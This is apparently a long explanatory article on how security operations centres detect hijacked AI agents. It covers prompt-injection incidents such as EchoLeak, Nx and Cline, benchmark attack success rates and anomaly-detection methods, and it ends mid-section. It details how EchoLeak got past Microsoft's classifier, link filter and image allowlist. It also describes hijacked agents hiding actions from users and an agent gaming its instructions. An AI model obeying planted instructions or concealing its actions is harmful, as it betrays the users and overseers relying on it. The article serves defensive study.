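# AI-assisted monitoring in security operations centres to detect and contain hijacked AI agents

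## What a security operations centre does and what it means to hijack an AI agent

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its systems, that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, usually around the clock. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, describes the role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past an organisation's preventive controls. SOCs developed to watch people's accounts and the laptops and servers those people use. Companies now also run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail, files, a browser or a command line. An agent reads messages and web pages that outsiders wrote, and it acts with real credentials. By planting instructions in that material, an attacker can sometimes hijack the agent, making it serve the attacker's goals. A SOC that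 hopes to catch hijacked agents will have to handle them within the routine it already uses for other attacks.

### One alert, from telemetry to containment

Suppose someone in a company's accounts department opens an emailed spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet starts a command line that contacts a server the company has never dealt with. The laptop records each step. Such records of what machines, accounts and applications do are called telemetry. On laptops and servers, much of it comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that logs a computer's activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, analysts can generally learn more about an intrusion from endpoint data than from network traffic.

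The records flow into a central system, most often a security information and event management system (SIEM). It collects logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts, according to *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article by David S, an NCSC security architect. An alert is a notice that a rule or a model has found something that may be an attack. For the spreadsheet, a one-line rule might raise an alert whenever a spreadsheet program starts a command line. Anomaly detection instead learns a baseline of what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of big companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds to thousands of detection rules.

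The alert now waits in a queue until a first-line analyst, known as tier 1, triages it by deciding whether to close, investigate or escalate it. For the spreadsheet, the analyst would want to know who sent the email, whether colleagues also received it, and whether the accounts team has a macro that does the same thing at the end of every month. If it does, the analyst closes the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language models in the tier 1 role, puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. An analyst under that load can dismiss a real attack or escalate harmless cases to people whose time is scarcer.

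An escalated alert goes to a tier 2 analyst, who investigates what the program did after it started, which accounts it used and whether other machines have contacted the same server. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and threat hunting, the search for attackers who have not triggered an alert. Once the investigation points to a real attack, someone has to contain it by cutting off the compromised agent, account or machine so that it can do no more harm. Here that would mean isolating the laptop through its EDR software, disabling the employee's account and blocking the server's address. Afterwards, the team finds the root cause and restores what the attacker changed.

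Containment can disrupt legitimate work when the analyst is wrong. For example, the accounts department may lose a working laptop on the day it pays salaries. Analysts therefore need to know in advance what they may switch off without asking. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the SOC's functions and authorities.

### Nights, weekends and outsourced monitoring

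In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), run by the security training organisation SANS and sponsored by the security software company Elastic, 79% of SOCs operated day and night. The usual size of a SOC was ten full-time staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness or holidays. A team of ten that must also investigate incidents and maintain its own tools will seldom have more than one or two people on shift at three in the morning.

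Sophos (2026) found that, in the 661 cases its staff handled between November 2024 and October 2025, intruders launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. If business hours are 40 of the week's 168 hours, 76% of the week falls outside them, and attackers who struck at random times would launch about that share of ransomware then. Attackers still seem to have some preference for quiet hours, but the simpler reason for night cover is that nights and weekends make up most of the week.

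Large organisations can pass monitoring from one SOC to another across time zones, which is called "follow the sun". Many others pay an outside company. Of the 443 respondents who told Crowley (2026) how they handle alert triage, about 41% outsourced at least some of it (55 entirely and 128 in part). Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* reports that the outside firm often covers the off-hours, or does the first-line triage and escalates to the customer's own staff. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* also describes a hybrid in which a company keeps monitoring and incident response in-house and outsources specialised work such as malware analysis.

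However, David S warns that outside analysts can lack knowledge of how a particular system is built and may respond more slowly than an internal team. He adds that in some modern cloud services, the people who run the service will probably recognise suspicious behaviour better than a general SOC analyst. This problem looks especially hard with AI agents, because an outside analyst who sees an agent send forty emails at night cannot easily tell whether it does so every night.

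### How an AI agent works

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The two work in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for unpaid invoices. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to generate its next call, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

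The ordered record of all this is the agent trace. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as a sequence of steps, each with three parts:

$$s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the tool the agent called at step $t$, $u_t$ stands for the arguments it supplied, and $o_t$ is what the tool returned. If the agent opens the folder "Invoices", then $a_t$ is the mail tool, $u_t$ names the folder, and $o_t$ holds the text of the emails inside, which outsiders wrote. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the content of $o_t$ but has no access to the model. The attack works if that content changes which tools the agent calls in later steps, and with what arguments.

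Prompt injection can work because everything reaches the model as one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares the problem with an older one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly built site executes them. Developers can fix this completely with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever is in the form as data. But a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling outside text and training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks there may never be a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

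His own example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no direct access to an AI system plants instructions in content that the system reads.

### Agent hijacking and its look-alikes

Tricking the model that scores CVs can only produce a bad score, but the same trick can make a model with tools move money or files. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent may read, and these lead the agent to take "unintended, harmful actions". CAISI sometimes treats the two terms as synonyms, as in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which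 describes a contest where at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 leading models. It is still useful to distinguish injection, the method, from hijacking, the result.

In CAISI's experiments, each scenario gives an agent a legitimate task from its user and places an attack in data the agent will encounter while doing it. The attack contains instructions to do something else, such as send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or download and run a program from an untrusted address. CAISI counts a hijacking only when the agent completes the attacker's task, so an agent that reads these instructions and carries on with its user's task has been attacked but not hijacked.

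People use the same word, or describe the same symptoms, for three other problems.

An agent can misbehave without an attacker. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of customer complaints might close them all unread. CAISI's request for information lists this separately, as the risk that an uncompromised model games its instructions or pursues the wrong objective. To a SOC, the agent's trace may look as odd as a hijacked agent's, but there is no planted text to find or intruder to shut out, and whoever built or instructed the agent has to fix the problem.

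An attacker can also use their own agent to break into a company. That agent is doing what its operator wants, so it has not been hijacked, and the SOC treats it as an outside intruder. CAISI left the use of agents for cyberattacks out of its request.

An attacker can also steal access to a model. With a stolen key, he can run his own prompts at the victim's expense while the victim's agents carry on as before. *Agent Hijacking*, a glossary entry from NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine identities, distinguishes this from hijacking, in which the attacker takes over the agent's behaviour, context and delegated authority as well as its access. NHIMG's definition also covers an attacker who seizes a running session without planting any text, which CAISI's does not. The entry notes that usage of the term is still evolving.

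One incident can involve several of these. For example, if a hijacked agent runs an attacker's program on the user's computer, the attacker can then carry out an ordinary intrusion and steal passwords and keys.

A hijacked agent is difficult for a SOC to handle because it can do damage without breaking in, using accounts its owner gave it and tools it is allowed to call. The SOC may also miss out on warnings from users, because nobody is watching an unattended agent to notice it behaving strangely. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their SOC, nearly as many as the 78% who named automated SIEM alerts.

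### Four measures of a detector

Vendors and researchers base their claims about detectors on four numbers. In a hypothetical month, a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions, attackers hijack 20 of them, and a detector scores every session.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hijacked sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

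Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are real attacks, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. An analyst working through that month's alerts will find about three false ones for every real one, even though the detector flags only 5% of harmless sessions.

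With $\pi$ for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, the four fit together in a formula that Abbasi and colleagues use to compare detectors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Anyone can use the formula to apply a test result to a different prevalence, assuming $R$ and $F$ stay as they were in the test. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector has not changed. No one can look up the right value of $\pi$. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of a company's sessions, and they run their calculations at values from 1% to 10%.

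Not everyone computes the "false positive rate" at the same stage. Ndichu and colleagues apply the term to existing alerts, as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious. A rate of 5% in that sense measures analysts' errors during triage and does not measure how many alerts the detector sent them.

### Three views and two questions

Supporters of monitoring an agent's behaviour argue that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so a SOC that records its tool calls can catch it. Others expect some planted instructions to succeed despite monitoring, and want fixed rules outside the model to prevent the agent from doing serious harm. Supporters of using AI for alert triage note that the alert queue is too long for the people on shift, and say a language model could work through it at any hour. Two open questions are whether detectors can raise few enough false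 alarms for every alert to be examined properly, and whether containment can reach a hijacked agent before it makes the tool call that does the damage.

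## What agent hijacking looks like in practice

Office mail assistants read text from strangers all day, and many can also send mail, so they are a convenient example for following a hijacking from start to finish.

### A hijacked mail assistant, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read and search her mailbox and send messages in her name. One new message, from a stranger, looks like a supplier's notice about delivery dates, but it also contains instructions for the assistant to look up recent contracts and send the prices to an outside address.

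| Step | What a defender could see, and where | Why the account may do it |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The mail gateway's log has the sender, the time and the results of the spam and malware checks. The message is plain text with no attachment. | Anyone may write to the manager. |
| The assistant opens the new messages | The mailbox audit log has an entry for each message. The agent trace also has their text, including the planted part. | The manager asked for a summary. |
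| The assistant searches for contracts | The audit log has the search. The trace has the search terms and everything that came back. | The assistant shares the manager's right to search her mailbox. |
| The assistant emails the prices out | The outgoing mail log has the recipient and the time. The trace has the full text. | The assistant may send mail for her, and she writes to outside firms every day. |
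| The assistant gives the manager her summary | The chat history has an ordinary summary that leaves out the search and the outgoing message. | This is the job she gave it. |

No step breaks an access rule. The search for old contracts is the first odd step, since summarising this morning's email does not require them, but an assistant drafting a reply to a supplier might run the same search. An analyst with only the mail log would find one short message to a new address. An analyst who also had the trace could put the stranger's text, the search and the outgoing message in order and compare them with what the manager asked for. EDR software on the manager's laptop would add little, because no unfamiliar program starts.

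The company may not have all these records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration by researchers that targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account and the web. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's endpoint telemetry might have no record of it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

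The manager is unlikely to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a fake marketing message makes the assistant mark a critical deadline email as read and leave it out of its summary. Most agent products let users look through the history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A SOC would also struggle to detect this version of the attack, because nothing leaves the company and marking an email as read is a routine mailbox event.

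### EchoLeak and the fake error reports

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a working demonstration of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attack started with a single email, which the victim did not need to open. Copilot could retrieve that email later, when the victim asked a question, and it could read any emails and files the victim could read.

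*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past one safeguard after another. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as a normal request to the human recipient. Copilot could not send email by itself, so they had it write the stolen data into a web address inside its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary outside links but missed links written in a less common format. The researchers then made the address point to an image, which the user's program would load without a click. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch outside addresses on request.

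A SOC watching the victim's network would therefore have seen a connection to a Microsoft service, which would hardly justify an alert in an office that uses Teams. The victim would have seen at most a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit because it worked against a product in use, but Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against a customer.

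Coding agents have similar entry points. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes "agentjacking" attacks, demonstrated by the firm Tenet Security, that trick these agents into running an outsider's code. Kaspersky, which sells security software, describes a demonstration that used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports without a login because errors often happen to anonymous visitors. The researchers submitted a fake report containing instructions, formatted like the data that coding agents receive from Sentry. Agents at more than a hundred companies responded by contacting the researchers. Security logs also contain text that outsiders can influence, so a language model that reads them faces the same risk.

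### The Nx packages, August 2025

In a real and damaging attack, attackers compromised Nx, a build tool that developers download about four million times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. They first exploited a flaw in the project's automation on GitHub, where Nx keeps its code. The flaw let them run commands by putting them in the title of a proposed code change, and they used it to steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm. No AI agent was involved up to this point.

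On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing malicious versions of a software package. Installing one ran a script that collected keys and tokens from the developer's computer and posted them in a public repository under the developer's own GitHub account. The script also looked for three command-line AI agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with the usual permission requests turned off and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets. The agents ran under the developer's user account, so they could read the developer's files.

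This is hijacking only in a loose sense, because the malware prompted the agents directly instead of planting instructions for them to read. The attacker already had a program running on the computer and used the agents as an additional tool.

The agents also contributed little to the harm, most of which came from the script's conventional code. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attack exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, and investigators verified over 2,000 of those secrets. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI agents installed. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and in many other cases an agent searched only Nx's own folder. The AI part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that part produced. Attackers later used the stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private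 repositories public. Wiz sells cloud security and has an interest in making attacks look serious, but its finding about the AI agents makes this one look less novel than the headlines did.

A member of the Nx community posted the first warning on GitHub about two hours after the first malicious release. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) gives the rest of the timeline. The attackers published two more versions seven minutes after the warning. At 02:44 UTC, a little over four hours after the first release, npm removed the malicious versions, and an Nx owner cut off the compromised account about an hour later. GitHub hid the repositories containing stolen secrets at 09:05.

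Few of the victims' security teams seem to have noticed. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected. One reason is that the stolen data went to employees' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs don't cover. Almost 90% of the exposed GitHub tokens still worked a day after GitHub hid the repositories.

The attack left signs on the computers themselves. Kurmi ran a malicious version under a monitoring product made by his employer, StepSecurity. The product flagged the installer's connections to GitHub and recorded a command that asked for the user's GitHub login token. This was an easy test, because StepSecurity was testing its own product on an attack it already knew about. Still, a package installer seldom has a good reason to ask for that token or to start an AI agent with its permission checks turned off. EDR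 software that records which program started which could catch both without any information about how the agent works.

### Cline, January and February 2026

A better example of hijacking through planted text is the attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to triage the problem reports ("issues") that people post on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the attack was possible because anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the issue's title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

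The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the project's code and write on issues, but not change code or publish releases. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the job that built Cline's nightly release. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could replace files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The nightly job held the publishing credentials, so the attacker could then steal them.

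In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw and reporting it to Cline on 1 January. He followed up by email and on social media but got no useful reply. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes.

Someone else had already used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of public GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, with a title that copied planted text from a test project Khan had left public. About five minutes later, the user closed it and changed the title to "user error". Khan, who had kept checking Cline's build logs on his own initiative, found strange failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the side effects of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. He could not be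 sure the intruder had come in through the triage agent, but the recovered issue makes this very likely.

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that Cline's credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

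Cline says the harm was low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder took no user data. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without the user's permission because it keeps running in the background with access to files and the command line. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. If so, Cline was lucky, because an attacker could have used the credentials exposed before 9 February to send malware to the millions of developers who use Cline's editor extension, according to Khan.

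Likhith also works for StepSecurity, whose monitoring service flagged the rogue release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline with a cryptographic record of their origin, but this one came from a user account and had no such record. This is a good result for anomaly detection, although it comes from the company that sells the service. But the monitor watched npm releases, so it had nothing to flag until 20 days after the hijacking. The rogue version stayed available for more than seven and a half hours after the alert.

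A SOC watching the triage agent would have had an earlier chance to detect the attack. An agent that sorts problem reports has little reason to install software from an address in an issue's title, and the session trace would have contained both the title and the command. After the attack, Cline removed the agent and said that any similar automation in future would be read-only, with no shell access.

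### Planted text on public websites

The Nx and Cline attacks both targeted software projects, whose records are unusually open to outside investigators. On the wider web, security companies have found many planted instructions but have reported much less about victims. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not a hijacking.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. According to Particle News, another security company, Forcepoint, found ten sets of planted instructions on live sites in April 2026. They included attempts to delete an agent's files, send $5,000 through PayPal and extract a secret key. One-pixel fonts, near-transparent lettering and similar tricks hid the text from human visitors. Google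 found 32% more malicious injections in its web scans in February 2026 than in November 2025.

The attempts are real, but the figures are counts of pages with planted text. An agent may never visit one of these pages, or may visit it and carry on with its task. The companies that counted the pages also sell protection against such attacks.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

Researchers can measure one part of the problem more directly by attacking agents. An early benchmark for this, AgentDojo from ETH Zurich, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. The banking tasks listed in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* include paying a bill for the user and, for the attacker, making a transfer that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. Software decides who succeeded by checking the final state of the simulated accounts,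 since a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same planted text.

In January 2025, CAISI published AgentDojo tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments. Since the model was the same in both tests, the whole increase came from the effort put into the attacks.

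CAISI also examined five tasks that an attacker might give a hijacked agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some combinations of task and attack must have been much harder than others. CAISI found large differences between tasks. Running a malicious script, which can lead to an ordinary intrusion, was among the easier ones.

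Small changes in the test setup can also affect how often attacks succeed. With AgentDojo's standard attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 48% of the original benchmark's tests and in 31% of those in the Inspect Evals version, which uses different software to run the agent.

These results are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models and attackers have found new methods. The security company Gray Swan later ran the competition in which at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, which included Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.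 Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition's 0.5% and CAISI's 81% measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that the problem has nearly gone. CAISI reported the success rate of its best finished attack, while the competition counted every attempt, including the many failures on the way to an attack that worked. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts for one success and can then reuse the successful attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that when Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones, which CAISI also noted.

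In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They did not test attacks that build over several turns, and switched off extended reasoning in most of the models.

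All of these models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to the agents that companies run at the end of 2026. In Gray Swan's reruns, Gemini 3 Pro resisted attacks much better than its predecessor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, as well as a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking agents in the software that customers use.

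### Why test results do not give prevalence

Dziemian of Gray Swan, which sells monitoring for agents, argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious problem because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded, so it doesn't apply to all of those inputs. Most of the emails that an office assistant reads are not hijacking attempts.

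The missing quantity is how often agents encounter attacks at all. Let $q$ be the share of sessions in which an agent reads planted instructions, and $s$ the share of those sessions in which the attack succeeds. The prevalence of hijacked sessions is then

$$\pi = q \times s$$

Tests measure $s$, but they cannot measure $q$ in a real company because they place an attack in every session, which sets $q$ to 1.

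Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack and 0.5% of attacks succeed, the company can expect about one hijacking every 200 days. If one session in 100 contains an attack and 8.5% succeed, it can expect eight or nine a day. Both success rates come from the same competition, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between the two attack frequencies.

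Abbasi and colleagues use a prevalence of 1% to 10% in their calculations. At a success rate of 8.5%, attackers would have to plant instructions in about 12% of all sessions to reach a prevalence of 1%. At CAISI's 81%, about 1.2% of sessions would be enough. Even a prevalence of 1% looks high for an ordinary office in an ordinary month, though a company that someone has singled out might reach it.

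Success rates in the field will also differ from those in tests. Real attackers can choose companies with weak models or careless permissions, and they can send the same message to thousands of people. But a spam filter may block the message before the agent reads it, or the agent may lack the tool that the attack needs.

Counting known incidents does not solve the problem, because the count misses hijackings that nobody noticed. The Cline hijacking became public largely because Khan was already watching the project's build logs and the intruder later published a package that anyone could inspect. A hijacked mail assistant that sends out a few contract prices and then delivers a normal summary leaves much less for an outsider to find.

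## How machine-learning anomaly detection works in round-the-clock security operations

In the Nx attack, a package installer started AI agents with their permission checks turned off, which is odd enough that an analyst could write a rule against it in advance. Such rules, often called signatures, describe a known sign of attack, such as a file's fingerprint, a server's address or one program starting another. They need little computing power, and an analyst can see at once why one raised an alert. However, they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. A signature for planted instructions is especially easy to avoid, because the attacker can reword the text, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

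Anomaly detection starts from a baseline of normal activity. Dorothy Denning set out the general scheme in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would have to use the system abnormally. Her model kept a statistical profile of how each user normally used files, programs and devices, and compared new activity with it. In one of her examples, an employee who leaks documents might log in at unusual hours or print on a remote printer they don't normally use. Like a hijacked agent, that employee has a valid account and permission for every step.

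### A baseline for one account

The simplest baseline is an average and a measure of spread. Suppose an agent's account normally makes 40 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 8. In one hour it makes 95. The usual score is the number of standard deviations from the average:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{95-40}{8} \approx 6.9$$

If a hijacked agent makes its usual 40 calls in an hour and one more to send a stolen email, the count is 41, about 0.1 standard deviations above its average. With an alert threshold of three standard deviations, an attacker could add 24 calls to an average hour, or one every two and a half minutes, without raising an alert.

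Even a score of 6.9 is not conclusive, because batch jobs and month-end work produce bursts, so activity counts seldom follow a bell curve. If they did, an hour that busy would occur by chance once in tens of millions of years. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and puts at most $1/z^2$ of observations $z$ or more standard deviations from the average. For a score of 6.9, that allows up to about 2% of hours, or roughly one every two days.

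Bursts also distort the baseline. Suppose ten of the 336 hours in a two-week baseline each contained a batch job of 400 calls. The average rises to about 51 and the standard deviation to about 62, so an hour with 95 calls now scores only 0.7. Scoring with the median and the typical distance from it avoids most of this problem, and the same hour would still score about 6.6.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the median in this way to compare each user with others in similar roles. The framework, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, also keeps a 14-day baseline of each user's login success rate and the applications, network addresses and devices they log in with. For each new login, it checks whether each attribute is new for that user, how rare it is, and how the user's recent activity compares with their usual rate.

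A similar check on email could detect an agent's email to a new address, which the hourly count does not track. The purchasing manager's mail assistant shared her account, so a baseline for it would mix her many outside emails with the assistant's. A baseline would be much more useful for an agent with its own account and a narrow job.

### Isolation forests and autoencoders

If a SOC set a separate threshold for each of twenty features of an event, it would miss events that are unusual only in combination. Two common methods score all the features together and do not need examples of past attacks.

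In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed separating unusual points directly instead of first building a profile of normal ones. The algorithm takes a random sample of events, picks a random feature, such as calls per hour, and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each part the same way until every event is alone or the tree of splits reaches a height limit. An event far from the others usually ends up alone after fewer splits than one in a crowd. The algorithm builds a hundred or more trees and averages the number of splits for each event.

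An event's score is

$$s=2^{-\bar{h}/c_n}, \qquad c_n=2\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)-2+\tfrac{2}{n}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the number of splits on the event's path, averaged over the trees, $n$ is the number of events in each tree's sample, and $c_n$ is the expected path length for an ordinary event. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies. With 256 events per tree, $c_n$ is about 10.2, so an event isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes an average of twelve splits scores 0.44.

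The burst of 95 calls would score high because it would also stand out on related features, such as messages read and data returned. The stolen email might differ from normal activity in only one of twenty features, the new recipient. Each split has a one-in-twenty chance of picking that feature, so many trees would score the event as ordinary and the average would barely change.

Ghantasala and colleagues found the same pattern when they added synthetic attacks to real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They measured AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless day. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC was 0.97 for password-guessing attacks and scans of many machines, 0.70 for a few successful logins from an unfamiliar computer, and 0.64 for one or two night-time logins to each of two or three new machines. An attacker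 who has hijacked an agent is likely to prefer the quieter attacks.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. It usually has a narrow middle layer, so it cannot simply copy the input and has to rely on regularities in the training data. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ features and an output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

$$e(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

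If an assistant normally sends few messages when it has read few, the network's output will reflect that pattern. A session in which the assistant read three messages and sent thirty would then produce a large error, even if each number is common on its own.

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared the two methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts at an Indonesian telecoms company had already judged. They trained the autoencoder only on harmless alerts and set its threshold to flag the 10% of them with the largest errors. They then sorted the alerts into 503 groups with identical features and found no overlap between the 32 groups that each method ranked highest. A SOC could therefore gain coverage by running both, but the lack of overlap also means that which alerts count as anomalous depends heavily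 on the method.

### Models of event sequences

Event counts don't capture the order of events, which can matter more than their number. A login system that opens a session, checks the password and then serves data is working normally. If the password check is missing from the log, something is wrong, even if every remaining entry is routine.

*DeepLog*, a 2017 paper by Du, Li and colleagues, treats a log as a kind of language. The software first strips the variable parts from each entry, so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". A neural network reads the last few entries in this form and estimates the probability of each possible next one. If the actual next entry is not among the few most probable, DeepLog flags it. A second model checks the stripped-out values and the time between entries.

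After training on less than 1% of the normal entries in a large log from the file-storage system HDFS, DeepLog was almost 100% accurate on the rest. However, the anomalies in that log are storage-system faults, which nobody was trying to disguise as normal activity. Du and colleagues also assumed that attackers could not alter the logs.

Later researchers replaced DeepLog's network with the transformer models used for language. These models are often too slow to process every log. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) reports that most take one to five seconds per log session, while real-time work requires less than a tenth of a second, and that nearly all fail on new log sources.

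*KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by first dividing a log into nested steps. It uses a language model to label each type of entry with a component, an action and a result, such as "session", "open" and "started". It can then check the order of actions within each component separately from the order of the components. Sequences that match known normal ones pass at once, and a language model examines only the unfamiliar ones, which made up 1.1% to 3.3% of the test data.

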